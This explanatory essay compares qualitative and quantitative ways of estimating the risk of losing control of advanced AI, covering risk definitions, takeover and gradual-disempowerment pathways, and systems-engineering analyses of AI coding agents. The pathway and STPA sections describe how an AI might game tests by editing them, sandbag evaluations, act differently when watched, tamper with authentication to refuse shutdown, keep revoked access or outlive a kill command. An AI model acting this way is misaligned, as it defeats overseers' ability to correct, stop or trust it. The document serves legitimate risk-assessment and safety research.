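# Qualitative and quantitative approaches to estimating the risk of losing control of advanced AI

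## Defining the event and the two approaches

In writing about artificial intelligence, loss of control means that humans can no longer reliably constrain, correct or stop an AI system. The worry is about as old as computing, and Alan Turing and Norbert Wiener both raised it. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good imagined a machine that could outdo people at every intellectual task, including designing better machines. Good thought humanity would not need to invent anything else after that, as long as the machine was docile enough to explain how to control it.

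California's SB 53 requires the developers of the most capable AI systems to publish how they assess catastrophic risks, including loss of control. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, explains that the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI has providers assess loss of control in every case, gauge its likelihood and severity, and decide whether the risk is acceptable. Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) write in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* that neither text defines loss of control fully enough to guide consistent oversight.

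A developer under such a duty needs a risk estimate, which can be qualitative or quantitative. In the qualitative approach, people reason in words along a pathway, the causal steps from a source of possible harm to the harm itself, and conclude that the outcome is remote, plausible or serious. In the quantitative approach, they put a probability on the outcome, or on each step towards it, by asking specialists, by forecasting or by building the kind of risk model that engineers use for nuclear reactors. Many documents mix the two. Comparing the approaches requires an account of what any risk estimate contains.

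### Risk as three answers

The standard account comes from Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*. A risk analysis, they proposed, answers three questions: what can happen, how likely it is, and what follows if it does. Each answer is a triplet of a scenario *s*, a likelihood *p* and a consequence *x*, and the risk is the whole set of triplets:

R = {(s, p, x)}

Kaplan (1997), in *The Words of Risk Analysis*, gave a short example in which the scenario is a fire or explosion, the likelihood is 0.01%, and the consequences are $100,000 of damage, two injuries, some environmental problems and embarrassment for the company.

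Without likelihoods, a risk estimate is only a list of hazards. Kaplan and Garrick give the example of the ocean, which is a hazard to everyone who crosses it but a much greater risk in a rowboat than in a liner. Similarly, an AI system's ability to copy itself to outside servers is a hazard, and the risk depends on what access the system has, who is watching it, and whether it has any tendency to copy itself. Much of the published work on loss of control describes hazards without estimating their likelihood.

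Kaplan and Garrick also rejected the common formula that risk is probability times consequence. The formula gives the same value to a one-in-ten chance of ten deaths and a one-in-a-million chance of a million deaths, though few people would treat them alike. They preferred to keep the whole curve, which is made by ordering the scenarios by severity and adding up their probabilities from the worst end, so that each point gives the chance of that much damage or more. Their figures for a 1,000-mile train shipment of spent nuclear fuel illustrate the detail this preserves. The chance that an accident gives at least one person even the smallest dose considered is about 1.17 in 100,000. The chance that at least 1,000 people receive a dose a million times larger is about 4.27 in a billion, which is roughly 2,700 times smaller.

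Any such list of scenarios is incomplete, as critics of early reactor studies complained. Kaplan and Garrick proposed adding a category for scenarios nobody has thought of and assigning it a probability. This category matters more for AI than for fuel trains, because analysts have no past AI catastrophes on which to base the rest of the list.

### Words, bands and numbers

Both kinds of estimate need scenarios and consequences, but they express likelihood differently. A qualitative estimate uses words or ranks. Paté-Cornell (2025), in *Quantitative Risk Analysis*, describes typical qualitative results as adjectives, such as calling a risk "small" or bigger than some other risk. A quantitative estimate gives a probability, or a range of probabilities, for a defined event over a defined period.

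Semi-quantitative estimates fall between the qualitative and quantitative approaches, placing likelihood and severity in numbered or ordered bands. *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026), from the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, presents a similar warning scale. It runs from 0, for normal operation, to 5, for a fundamental failure of control mechanisms. The levels rise as worrying incidents become more widespread and more harmful. Level 4 is worse than level 2, but not necessarily twice as bad, and neither level can be converted into a probability of catastrophe.

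Paté-Cornell's main complaint about verbal estimates is that they don't capture dependence, where one failure makes another more likely. Suppose an AI system has two safeguards, a monitor and a shutdown procedure, and each fails one time in a hundred. Both fail one time in 10,000 if the failures are independent, but one time in a hundred if whatever defeats the monitor always defeats the shutdown procedure too. An analyst who rates each failure "unlikely" can't distinguish these cases, and a system able to deceive its overseers is the kind of common cause that would link the failures. Paté-Cornell accepts verbal judgment where the right precaution is obvious or an emergency leaves no time for anything else.

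The opposite complaint is that numerical estimates of loss-of-control risk have no sound basis. Carlucci and colleagues considered quantitative modelling but decided against it because they found no established way to break the pathways into measurable steps, no catastrophic precedents to count, and no mature tests of propensity (how readily a system behaves in a given way). *On how to conceptualise and describe risk* reports a stronger view, expressed by the risk scholar Andy Stirling in 2007, that risk assessment without strong knowledge of probabilities and outcomes is irrational, unscientific and potentially misleading.

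Paté-Cornell's objection is about what an analyst can do with words once the evidence is in, and the dependence problem exists whether or not anyone has data. Carlucci and colleagues object that evidence is missing, but a verbal analysis lacks that evidence too. They concede that, under their own alternative, other analysts working from the same sources would plausibly have identified different hazards.

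### Probability and frequency

Part of the disagreement over numerical estimates arises because "probability" has two meanings. Kaplan and Garrick reserved "frequency" for the result of repeated trials, such as the share of turbines that trip in a year, and used "probability" for a degree of belief, now usually called subjective probability. To define the scale, they imagined a well-mixed basket of 1,000 numbered coupons. A probability of 0.632 means the confidence you would have in drawing a coupon numbered 632 or less. You can use the same scale for a horse race or an event that has never occurred.

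Kaplan later separated three ways of stating a likelihood, and estimating the risk of losing control of AI requires all of them. Minor incidents recur, so their likelihood can be stated as a frequency. For example, a company could count how often its coding agents exceed their permissions in a million runs. Human extinction could happen only once, so any probability assigned to it is a degree of belief, like the odds given to a single mission to Mars. For a system not yet deployed, the rate of minor incidents is a real but unknown quantity, so it is best stated as a probability distribution over possible rates.

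Paté-Cornell uses dice to illustrate a related distinction. With a fair die, the only uncertainty is how the next throw will land, which statisticians call aleatory uncertainty. Uncertainty about whether the die is loaded is epistemic, meaning it comes from missing knowledge. Most uncertainty about severe loss of control is epistemic.

Kaplan and Garrick did not consider subjective probabilities mere opinion. They cited the physicist E. T. Jaynes for the principle that two reasoners with identical background knowledge must assign identical probabilities, and they argued that probability is needed most when data are scarce. The principle is hard to apply to loss of control of AI because specialists have different backgrounds and disagree about what future systems will be able to do, how they will tend to behave, and where people will deploy them. A subjective probability for loss of control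 therefore depends on a good deal of personal judgment as well as evidence, and because the event is one-off, nobody can later check whether 5% was a better estimate than 10%.

### What counts as losing control

Estimating the risk of losing control of advanced AI first requires defining the event, and the definitions in use cover very different things. A hypothetical case helps to separate them. A coding agent inside an AI company ignores an instruction and wipes a database. Engineers notice half an hour later and find that no backup survives.

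The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific review written for governments (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), would not count it. The report's glossary describes AI systems coming to operate outside anyone's control, "with no clear path to regaining control". Its chapter on the subject instead requires that regaining control be extremely costly or impossible. The same event can meet one definition and not the other. If control could be regained only by switching off every data centre on a continent, the ruinous expense would meet the chapter's definition, but the event would arguably not meet the glossary's, because a clear path would exist.

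Bengio and colleagues also confine their chapter to active loss of control, in which AI systems undermine oversight. In passive loss of control, people come to rely on AI for so many decisions that their own influence fades. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) contrasts the older picture, in which a system either crosses a threshold or does not, with this slower one, in which people gradually lose control through drift and dependency. To estimate the risk of the slower kind, an estimator has to choose the point at which it counts as having happened, because otherwise it has no date.

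Apollo Research's *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) divides loss of control into three degrees instead of treating it as a single event. Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, reviewed 130 works, extracted 12 concrete scenarios and compared them by severity and persistence, meaning how hard the harm is to interrupt once it has begun. "Deviation", which includes the wiped database, covers harm too small to reach the economic threshold that United States agencies use for national-level events. "Bounded" loss of control causes great damage and is difficult but possible to contain. "Strict" loss of control is permanent and maximally severe, which Apollo Research equates with human extinction.

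*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) restates the scheme by rating severity and persistence as low or high. Deviation is low on both, bounded loss of control is high only on severity, and strict loss of control is high on both. This version has no category for a mild harm that nobody can stop. It is also hard to place a future in which humanity survives but permanently loses its say in what happens, which many people who worry about loss of control have in mind.

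Tkeshelashvili and colleagues define loss of control as an AI system departing so far from its authorised limits that the human operator can no longer prevent, constrain or reverse unwanted outcomes. They set no minimum level of harm, so the database case seems to qualify. A bill in the United States Senate, S. 2938, uses a broader definition. They summarise it as covering a system that behaves contrary to human instruction or operates beyond its intended scope, among other triggers. The agent in the database case would have met that definition even if an engineer had stopped it in time. Under so broad a definition, loss of control within a year is close to certain, and its probability is almost no guide to the risk of catastrophe.

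Carlucci and colleagues define loss of control within a developer's own systems. It occurs when people can no longer reliably constrain, audit, reverse or halt the changes that AI makes to code, infrastructure, evaluation or deployment in time to prevent serious harm to the organisation or to society. Timing matters because a monitor that takes 30 minutes to raise an alarm gives people control over slow harms but not over an agent that finishes in five minutes. The wiped database would be evidence of loss of control if the damage was serious, though one incident may not show that control has become unreliable.

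They also distinguish the developer's losses from society's. If model files are stolen, the company loses intellectual property, while everyone else may face the uncontrolled spread of a dangerous system. The House of Lords Library makes a similar distinction when it notes that the impact of losing control would depend on the system's powers and objectives. The chance of losing control and the chance of disaster therefore need separate estimates.

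### Four things to fix

An estimate of the risk of losing control of advanced AI has a clear meaning only if its author specifies the event, its severity, the period covered and any conditions assumed. Each of these choices can affect the estimate.

The estimated risk of losing control of AI depends on how severe an event must be to count. Suppose an analyst judges that the worst AI incident of the next ten years will be a deviation with probability 90%, a bounded loss of control with probability 5% and a strict one with probability 1%, leaving 4% for no incident at all. Adding these probabilities from the most severe outcome down, as Kaplan and Garrick do, the analyst can truthfully report the "risk of loss of control" as 1% if only strict loss counts, 6% if bounded loss also counts, or 96% if deviations count too.

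The period matters almost as much. A steady chance of 0.5% a year comes to about 5% over ten years and about 31% over 75. (A steady rate is itself a doubtful assumption for a technology that changes this fast.)

Estimates of this risk can appear to conflict when some are conditional and others are not, and the difference is easy to miss. Suppose someone thinks it 50% likely that anyone builds AI systems capable of escaping control by a certain date, and 10% likely that control fails by then if such systems exist. The overall chance is the product of the two, 5%. A colleague who shares both beliefs may publish only the conditional figure, 10%, leading readers to think the two disagree.

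Published figures often leave one or more of these unspecified. All four figures in the table seem to give the chance of something going badly wrong.

| Source | Figure | Event | Period | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tkeshelashvili and colleagues | 5% | The worst-case loss of control | None stated | None stated |
| Carlucci and colleagues | Zero | A catastrophic loss of control | All of history so far | The AI systems that people have built to date |
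| Kaplan | 0.01% | A fire or explosion | None stated | None stated |
| Kaplan and Garrick | 0.00117% | An accident exposes at least one person to fallout | One 1,000-mile journey | The fuel shipment goes ahead |

Tkeshelashvili and colleagues argue that a probability as low as 5% should be enough to make governments treat the matter as a security priority, but they do not claim that 5% is the true probability. The zero is an observed frequency, and it puts no comparable limit on the probability for later systems because the ones that cause most concern do not yet exist. Kaplan's 0.01% only illustrates the form an answer would take. The fuel train is the only case in which all four things are settled. Engineers could settle them because they knew what a train was, how far it would travel and what a dose of radiation does.

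Nobody has that kind of basis for estimating the risk from advanced AI, but specialists still have to advise on it. Some offer an argument about how control might fail, and others give a percentage. What conclusions about the size of the risk can each approach justify?

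## Building a pathway from hazard to loss of control

A qualitative estimate of the risk of losing control of AI depends on a pathway from hazard to loss of control, which analysts build from different starting points. Some start with the aims of an AI system and work out what a capable system would do to achieve them. Others start with society and ask how people could lose influence even if no AI system tried to take it. Safety engineers start with the people, rules and software meant to control an AI system, and look for ways they could fail to do so.

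### From misaligned goals to takeover

The best-known pathway has five steps:

1. People build and deploy AI systems that can plan and act capably towards an aim.
2. At least one of these systems is misaligned, meaning that it pursues aims its developers or users did not intend.
3. Gaining power and avoiding shutdown would help the system achieve those aims, so it tries to do both.
4. It evades the people and software overseeing it.
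5. It gains enough power that humans can no longer take control back.

Omohundro (2008), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would share certain tendencies unless someone deliberately counteracted them. He expected such systems to act as though they had a utility function, a formula that scores how desirable each outcome is. In a talk posted online by his organisation, Self-Aware Systems (2009), he gave the example of a chess-playing system that also has to play checkers. The system must decide which game matters more before it acts, and a utility function lets it do this by scoring both on one scale.

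This picture of a capable planner assumes that a system's choices are consistent enough to reflect a single stable ranking of outcomes. An agent whose behaviour changes with the wording of a request may have no such ranking. Omohundro thought that systems able to improve themselves would be driven to clarify their goals, so their inconsistency would be temporary. His argument applies only if systems do redesign themselves, or if ordinary training has the same effect.

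Bostrom (2012) argued in *The superintelligent will* that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal, so a very intelligent system would not necessarily have sensible aims. He called this the orthogonality thesis. The thesis is only about what is possible, and developers don't pick aims at random, so the pathway also needs a reason to expect that training will go wrong.

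*STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere et al., 2025) describes two ways this could happen. A developer may reward something slightly different from what they want, or they may reward the right thing and still get a system that has learned another aim, one that produced good behaviour in every test. Suppose a company rewards a coding agent whenever its code passes a set of tests. An agent that aims to write working code and one that aims to pass tests will score about the same until they meet a task where the easiest way to pass is to edit the tests. For the pathway to continue, the difference must survive the developer's checks and reflect a lasting aim rather than a bad habit that appears in a few odd situations.

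Omohundro's shared tendencies matter most at the next step, towards power. He expected advanced systems to protect themselves from harm, acquire resources and stop anyone from modifying their utility functions. Under Bostrom's more general instrumental convergence thesis, sufficiently intelligent agents with very different final goals will pursue similar intermediate ones, because the same things are useful to all of them. A system that proves theorems and a system that sells shoes both do worse if someone switches them off, and both can do more with extra computing power.

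This assumes that the system's aim is open-ended enough to make gaining more power worthwhile. A system that only has to book a flight by noon gains little from controlling a data centre, and would probably be stopped if it tried. Even when power would be useful, a system may not try to get it. Omohundro's tendencies hold only where nobody has counteracted them, so a developer who trains a system to accept shutdown is trying to break the pathway at this point.

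Barrett and colleagues give several examples of how a system might then evade oversight. It could recognise when it is being tested and behave well until the risk of detection is low. It could hide abilities during an evaluation, leading the developer to choose safeguards built for a weaker system. It could also tamper with the mechanism that checks who is giving orders, then refuse a shutdown command by claiming that the real operator is an impostor. All of these examples assume that the system understands its situation well and leaves no sign of the evasion in its logs or behaviour. Concealment also has to last, since a single failure could alert the developer.

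Takeover requires much more than evasion. A system that has copied itself to an outside server still needs enough money, computing power or influence over people to withstand a response from governments, companies and other AI systems. It then has to keep that power. If people regained control, even after a damaging struggle, Apollo Research would class the episode as a bounded loss of control.

Apollo Research's *A Loss of Control Threat Map for AI Research and Development* (2026) applies this kind of reasoning to companies that use AI systems to do their own AI research. The map covers highly capable systems that the developer has deployed for AI research and that are both misaligned and prone to scheme. Scheming means covertly pursuing aims that the developer does not share. Because a scheming system hides its intentions, a developer could deploy one without knowing.

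The main worry is that a misaligned system could pass its misalignment on to the more capable systems it helps to build. The first misaligned system would then not need to be strong enough to take over, because one of its successors might be. Apollo Research doesn't assume that the system can carry out every action perfectly or always escape detection. But it does assume misalignment and scheming, so its map describes how control could fail under those conditions, not how often they hold. The map also leaves out pathways in which a person carries out some of the steps, for example by helping a system to escape.

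Apollo Research's earlier playbook describes a "state of vulnerability", in which at least one advanced system has, or could get, enough capability, resources and permissions for a single trigger to cause a bounded or strict loss of control. Developers and customers could put a system in this position by granting it access because doing so is profitable, or the system could expand its own access. The trigger could be misalignment or an ordinary malfunction. On this account, aligning every system with its developer's intentions would remove misalignment as a trigger, but a malfunction could still cause a loss of control.

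### Losing influence without a takeover

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe a pathway to loss of control that requires neither a hostile AI nor a sudden jump in capability. They argue that economies, cultures and governments serve human interests partly because people vote, boycott and complain, but mostly because these systems can't run without human work and thought. If AI could replace both, these systems would be under less pressure to provide what people want.

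The economic part of the argument starts with the economy's dependence on people. Kulveit and colleagues note that consumer spending makes up about 70% of US output, and that labour's share of that output has stayed near 60% for over a century. People earn money by working, and businesses supply what people with money want to buy. A firm that replaces its staff with cheaper and faster AI systems gains an advantage, and its competitors have to follow. As wages shrink, households have less influence over what the economy produces.

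Labour's share of income has survived a century of automation, which may be evidence against this prediction. Kulveit and colleagues reply that earlier machines took over narrow tasks and left people to move into more complex ones, whereas AI may be able to replace human thinking in nearly all tasks. The pathway therefore depends heavily on how complete the replacement is. If a few essential tasks still needed people, those people might keep considerable bargaining power.

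Something similar could happen to governments. They currently need citizens to pay taxes, staff offices and serve in the police and army, and a ruler who mistreats people too badly risks losing their cooperation. Kulveit and colleagues compare a future AI-run state to countries that live off oil income, whose governments depend less on their citizens and tend to be less answerable to them. The comparison supports the view that governments become less answerable as they need their citizens less. It can't show how far this would go, because every government so far, even in oil states, has needed human officials and soldiers.

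AI might remove a biological limit on culture. An ideology that destroys the people who hold it eventually has nobody left to spread it. If AI systems could create and spread ideas among themselves, a harmful ideology would no longer depend on its human followers surviving.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people may stay comfortable or even become richer while their share of influence falls towards zero. In absolute disempowerment, they can no longer meet basic needs, perhaps because AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy. Standard economic statistics might not reveal relative disempowerment, since output could be growing fast. The paper therefore proposes other measures, such as AI's share of national output and the fraction of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI systems.

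Kulveit and colleagues argue that even if people notice the problem and use one institution to correct another, the correction can move the problem elsewhere. Suppose a government taxes AI companies and pays every household an income. This meets households' basic needs but makes them dependent on a state that no longer depends on their taxes. Companies that profit from replacing workers would also have more money to lobby against the policy. All of this could happen while each AI system follows its instructions, which is why Kulveit and colleagues think aligning individual systems would not be enough.

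*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) draws a version of this scenario as a flowchart. Capable AI comes into widespread use, which displaces people from economically viable jobs and leaves them unable to afford what they need to survive. The flowchart makes it easy to see where a policy could interrupt the pathway, for instance by guaranteeing incomes after jobs have gone. But it is too simple to show that, on Kulveit and colleagues' account, a guaranteed income could also deepen people's dependence on the state.

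Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that gradual scenarios leave out most of what societies do when they feel threatened. He argues that in Kulveit and colleagues' paper, feedback loops only make matters worse and technology pushes society in one direction. People act on what they believe is coming, as when customers who expect a bank to fail withdraw their money and cause the failure. Widespread fear of AI could likewise produce protest movements, bans or serious political conflict long before anyone became powerless.

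This criticism is fair but somewhat overstated. Kulveit and colleagues do discuss resistance and give reasons why it might fail, but they don't explain how strong it would be or under what conditions it would succeed. The pathway depends on the pressures towards replacement prevailing almost everywhere and for a long time. Jedlička expects more possible branches, including reversals, but he doesn't conclude that the future is safe. He thinks that conflict over the approach of advanced AI could itself cause some of the worst disruption.

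### Tracing failures of control with STPA

A company that runs AI agents has more immediate questions, such as who can stop an agent and how quickly. Aviation and nuclear engineers have methods for answering such questions, and researchers have started applying these methods to AI. One method is System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which builds on safety engineer Nancy Leveson's work. In Leveson's account, accidents are failures of control that can happen even when every component works as intended.

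Simon Mylius's *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) applied STPA to an AI company's coding agent, focusing on the loss of sensitive information. In June 2026, Carlucci and colleagues studied a similar case but focused on loss of control. They modelled a generic developer whose agents write code and have access to the company's infrastructure. Based on public documents, mainly from Anthropic and OpenAI, they assumed that the developer already monitors its agents, requires human review of their code and restricts what at least some of them can do. They then looked for what could go wrong despite these safeguards.

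STPA begins with losses, the outcomes that the people responsible for a system consider unacceptable. Carlucci and colleagues list six, including the theft of intellectual property, damage to the company's reputation, and the loss of human control over its code or infrastructure. The analysts then identify hazards. In STPA, a hazard is a state of the system that will lead to a loss if outside conditions are bad enough. This is narrower than the usual meaning, a source of possible harm. The paper lists eight hazards, including one in which the safeguards don't match what the deployed model can do and another in which agents act faster than anyone can detect a problem and intervene.

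Reversing each hazard gives a rule for the system to obey, for example that safeguards must always match the model's abilities. If that fails, further rules from Carlucci and colleagues require first detecting the mismatch and restricting the model, and then, if harm has already occurred, halting the model and auditing everything it did.

The next step is to draw the control structure, a diagram of who can give orders to whom and what information comes back. The diagram for the coding agent has three controllers: a safety and security team, a software engineer, and the agent, which controls the codebase by changing it. Each controller acts on its own understanding of the thing it controls. An engineer who still thinks of the agent as the weaker model it replaced last week may give it too much freedom, even when all the equipment is working.

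The analysts then take every order in the diagram and ask how it could be unsafe. A controller might fail to give a necessary order, give one that causes harm, give it too early or too late, or stop it too soon or continue it for too long. For example, a safety team that can shut down a running agent could leave a dangerous one running, shut down one that is working normally, or shut down a dangerous one after its harmful output is already in use.

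Finally, the analysts write loss scenarios, which explain how each unsafe action could come about. A kill command might come too late because the team sees the danger but has to wait for internal approval, or because the warning sits in a queue. Scenarios also cover commands that are correct and timely but have no effect. An agent may have started other processes that keep running after it stops, or a saved credential may let it keep access that an engineer has just withdrawn.

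Carlucci and colleagues used a language model to generate about 250 such scenarios, which they then checked. They used a separate instance of the model to group the scenarios into about 30 general types. Most types are familiar organisational problems, such as excessive trust in a tool that has worked well so far. A few involve an AI system acting against its controllers, for instance by taking evasive action just before shutdown.

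Barrett and colleagues offer a way to search more thoroughly for loss scenarios. They took a simple case, in which humans control a system that contains an AI, and asked for each component how the characteristics of advanced AI could cause a failure. The result is a table of prompts for other analysts. It includes the step from misaligned aims to evasion, in the form of an AI that obeys orders only when they don't interfere with its goals. It also includes some human failures, such as managers who may refuse to shut down a system their business depends on, and regulators who may relax a rule because no accident has happened, even if that was luck.

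They tried the prompts on an invented case of an intelligence agency using AI agents to scan chat messages for bomb threats, and found them easy to apply. This shows that the table is usable, but they didn't compare it with other methods, so it is unclear whether analysts would find more with it. The table also leaves out groups of interacting AI agents and systems that modify their own training, which are central to Apollo Research's worry about automated AI research.

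### What published safety plans leave out

STPA analyses a control structure, which outsiders have to reconstruct from what companies publish. Carlucci and colleagues therefore used a related method, System-Theoretic Early Concept Analysis (STECA), which engineers use to find gaps in the plan for a system before building it. STECA starts from a document describing who will control the system, what they can do and what information they will receive.

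AI companies don't publish such a document, so Carlucci and colleagues wrote one for their generic developer by combining company safety frameworks, system cards and risk reports with California and EU law. They converted it into a table of 21 control relationships. Each row should name a controller, what it does, what it acts on and how it learns about the result. Where the sources lacked this information, they recorded a gap instead of guessing. They found about 50 points where the plan was incomplete or inconsistent.

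The plan was fairly detailed about monitoring and access controls. It was much vaguer about who is in charge of them, and for four important tasks no source named anyone responsible:

- maintaining the policy on which sensitive resources a model can access
- assessing catastrophic risk from the company's internal use of AI, and summarising it every quarter
- pausing or restricting a model when confidence in it falls
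- reporting safety incidents to the regulator

California's SB 53 requires both the risk assessment and the incident reports. Companies may well have people doing all four jobs, as Carlucci and colleagues acknowledge, but outsiders can't confirm it. Similarly, the sources describe how the software that enforces restrictions on agents blocks forbidden commands, but not who decides what it should forbid or who notices when years of small exceptions have made the rules too loose.

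The authors also report an imbalance in who can widen or narrow the use of a model. A senior safety officer can authorise temporary internal use before a full audit is complete, but the authors found nobody with matching authority to pull a model back. This finding is less clear-cut than it appears, because another row of their table lists the same officer as making decisions about scaling, including whether to restrict the scope of deployment. The gap therefore seems narrower than they report. The public documents don't specify who can withdraw a model that is already running, or what information would prompt them to do it.

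The analysts then compare each requirement with outside evidence, such as research and whistleblower accounts, and mark it as met, violated or unknown. They turn every unknown into a specific question for the company, which is perhaps the most practical result of the method. For example, a regulator could ask the company to name who has the power to pause a model.

### How working safeguards wear down

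STPA and STECA examine how people intend a system to work. The Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM), developed by the safety researcher Erik Hollnagel, is for cases where ordinary variations in people's work combine to produce a dangerous result without any single failure. Analysts divide the work into functions and trace how the output of each affects the others.

Carlucci and colleagues modelled six functions: a developer using the agent, the agent writing code, people and software deciding whether to accept the code, a team monitoring the agent's activity, the supply of computing infrastructure, and the setting of company policies. They used the connections between these functions to derive four ways that good safeguards could deteriorate.

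Safeguards can weaken through drift. Over several months, staff might grant exceptions to access rules, remove monitoring alerts that never seem to catch anything, and keep the same number of reviewers while the agents produce far more code. Each change is reasonable alone, but staff make them all under the same pressure to work faster, and they all weaken oversight. Safeguards that were supposed to back each other up start missing the same problems, which is the kind of dependence that Paté-Cornell warned verbal estimates can hide.

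A sudden gap can also open when the company replaces a model, because the monitoring is still based on how the old model behaved. The remaining two patterns make human checks less independent. As agents write more of the code, tests and documentation, reviewers increasingly judge new work against standards that earlier agents helped to create. Agents also submit their code with their own explanation of it, so even a careful reviewer with plenty of time may confirm the explanation instead of examining the code.

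These patterns are plausible, but Carlucci and colleagues had no data from inside a company to show whether they occur. FRAM works best when analysts can watch people do their jobs, but public documents mostly describe how the jobs should be done. The method also assumes that everyone is trying to do the work properly, so an analyst would need to return to the reasoning about misaligned goals if an agent were deliberately adapting to avoid the monitors. Carlucci and colleagues abandoned two other patterns, one because the assumed safeguards made it unrealistic and the other because it amounted to ordinary software maintenance.

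### Checking for gaps, and why analysts disagree

Analysts check an STPA partly by filling in a grid that lists every order on one side and the ways an order could be unsafe on the other. Carlucci and colleagues' grid has seven orders and four types of unsafe action, and they filled 19 of its 28 cells. The rows for two of the safety team's powers show how the check works.

| Order | Not given when needed | Given when not needed | Too early or too late | Stopped too soon or continued too long |
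|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kill the agent | A dangerous agent keeps running | The team stops a normal agent | The harmful output is already out | Blank |
| Replace the agent's output with a trusted model's | Harmful output gets through | The team replaces normal output | Blank | Blank |

An empty cell in the grid can mean that the analysts found no danger or that they didn't think of one. For example, if killing an agent too late is dangerous, replacing its output too late would seem to be dangerous for the same reason. The team might also stop replacing outputs before the problem is over. Reviewers can't tell from the grid which explanation is right, but they can see which cells to ask about.

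Analysts can also trace each scenario back to its unsafe action, hazard and loss, which exposes scenarios that lead to no loss and losses with no apparent cause. Using several methods also helps. STECA revealed that nobody in the public record maintains the rules that restrict agents, and FRAM suggested how those rules might then drift. The takeover and disempowerment arguments have no comparable grid, so finding missing steps is left mainly to critics such as Jedlička, who pointed out the omission of organised resistance.

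None of these checks can prove that a list is complete. Barrett and colleagues say they know of no hazard analysis technique, including STPA, that is guaranteed to find every hazard. Analysts still need Kaplan and Garrick's category for scenarios nobody has thought of, however carefully they fill in the grid.

Two analysts using the same documents and method can produce different lists because they make different choices early on. Carlucci and colleagues chose losses that matter to an AI company. An analyst working for a government might start with deaths or the failure of a power grid, which would lead to different hazards and bring regulators and customers into the control structure. Analysts must also decide how much detail to include. Treating "monitoring" as one activity makes the diagram readable, but it can hide a failure in the handover between an automated filter and the person reading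 its results.

Later judgments add to the differences. Carlucci and colleagues link a late kill command to excessive permissions, poor checking of outputs and mismatched safeguards. They do not link it to the hazard of agents acting faster than people can intervene, which another analyst might consider the most obvious connection. Grouping scenarios is equally subjective, and they warn that using language models may have skewed which scenarios they considered. They describe their results as a list of candidates.

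Careful records make these disagreements easier to locate, though they don't remove them. Two analysts can compare their losses, diagrams and grids to see where they disagree, which is much harder if each has only written that loss of control is "plausible". But a company still wouldn't know which hazard to deal with first. Carlucci and colleagues deliberately did not rank their hazards, because that would require incident histories and monitoring data that only developers have.

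## What a pathway argument shows about likelihood

A pathway explains how people could lose control of an AI system. Most writers who describe one also make a claim about how likely that outcome is. Some call it plausible, while others say it will happen unless someone prevents it. These claims differ in strength, and good evidence for a weak claim may not support a stronger one.

### Four grades of claim

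Take the step in which an AI system resists shutdown. A writer could make any of four claims about it.

| Grade | Example | What would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Possible | An AI system could resist shutdown | Nothing known rules it out |
| Plausible | Ordinary training could produce a system that resists shutdown | A known mechanism that could cause it |
| Default | Ordinary training will produce such a system unless someone prevents it | Repeated results, or a tested theory of training |
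| Probability | There is a 10% chance that such a system will exist by 2035 | Evidence about the default and about how well prevention works |

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is a claim about what is possible. Showing that an outcome is plausible requires a mechanism that could bring it about. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, collects several examples of training that went wrong. One agent, rewarded for reducing the number of dry tomato plants it could see, learned to put a bucket over its head and stop watering. Another learned to open chests with keys but came to value the keys as well. When keys were plentiful, it collected them and ignored the chests.

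These cases show that training can produce aims nobody intended, but not how often it does, since the agents were simple and operated in small artificial environments. To argue that bad aims are the default, a researcher would have to train many systems without special precautions and count how many develop bad aims, or have a theory of training that has already predicted such results correctly.

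Bostrom made a claim of this grade in 2014, writing that "the default outcome of the creation of machine superintelligence is existential catastrophe" (quoted in Gallow, *Instrumental Divergence*). Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that AI systems trained by anything like current methods will have alien preferences and, once they are more powerful than people, will kill everyone as a side effect. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, a reply to Yudkowsky and Soares, objects that they offer no theory that data could refute. It is reasonable to ask for such a theory in support of a default claim, because if training normally gives systems alien preferences, the effect should show up in some form in systems that people can already train.

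Even strong support for the claim that an outcome is the default doesn't establish how likely it is, because people may act to prevent it. Suppose advanced AI systems would certainly escape control without precautions, and that precautions work 95% of the time. If developers always take them, the probability of escape is 5%. An outcome can also be likely enough to worry about without being the default, as when a rare malfunction disables a safeguard.

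### Do most goals favour power?

In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) made the best-known attempt to prove a default tendency. They modelled an agent that moves between a finite number of states and collects a reward in each. A reward function sets the reward for each state, and an optimal policy is a rule for acting that earns as much reward as possible. They kept the environment fixed, varied the reward function, and asked what optimal policies usually do.

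For example, suppose an agent can settle permanently in any one of four states, one of which is being switched off, and cares only about its long-run average reward. Rewards of 4, 3, 2 and 1 can be assigned to the four states in 24 ways. Being switched off gets the top reward in only six of these, and in the other 18 the agent does best by staying on. If the agent could settle in 999 states besides shutdown, shutdown would be best in one of every 1,000 arrangements.

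If a reward function makes shutdown best, swapping the reward for shutdown with the reward for another final state produces a reward function that makes staying on best. Turner and colleagues generalised this to environments in which one set of long-run outcomes contains a relabelled copy of another. In these environments, at least as many arrangements of the rewards lead optimal agents to the larger set as to the smaller one. In Pac-Man, for example, an agent that dies immediately can reach only the "game over" screen, while one that stays alive can reach thousands of possible endings. Staying alive is therefore optimal under most reward functions, although few of them resemble the game's actual scoring.

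In a sequel, *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), Turner and Prasad Tadepalli raised the lower bound for a small environment from half of the arrangements to three-quarters. They suggested that perhaps one reward function in a million makes dying immediately the best choice for Pac-Man. They also extended the argument to agents that choose imperfectly, as long as changing their goals can redirect what they do.

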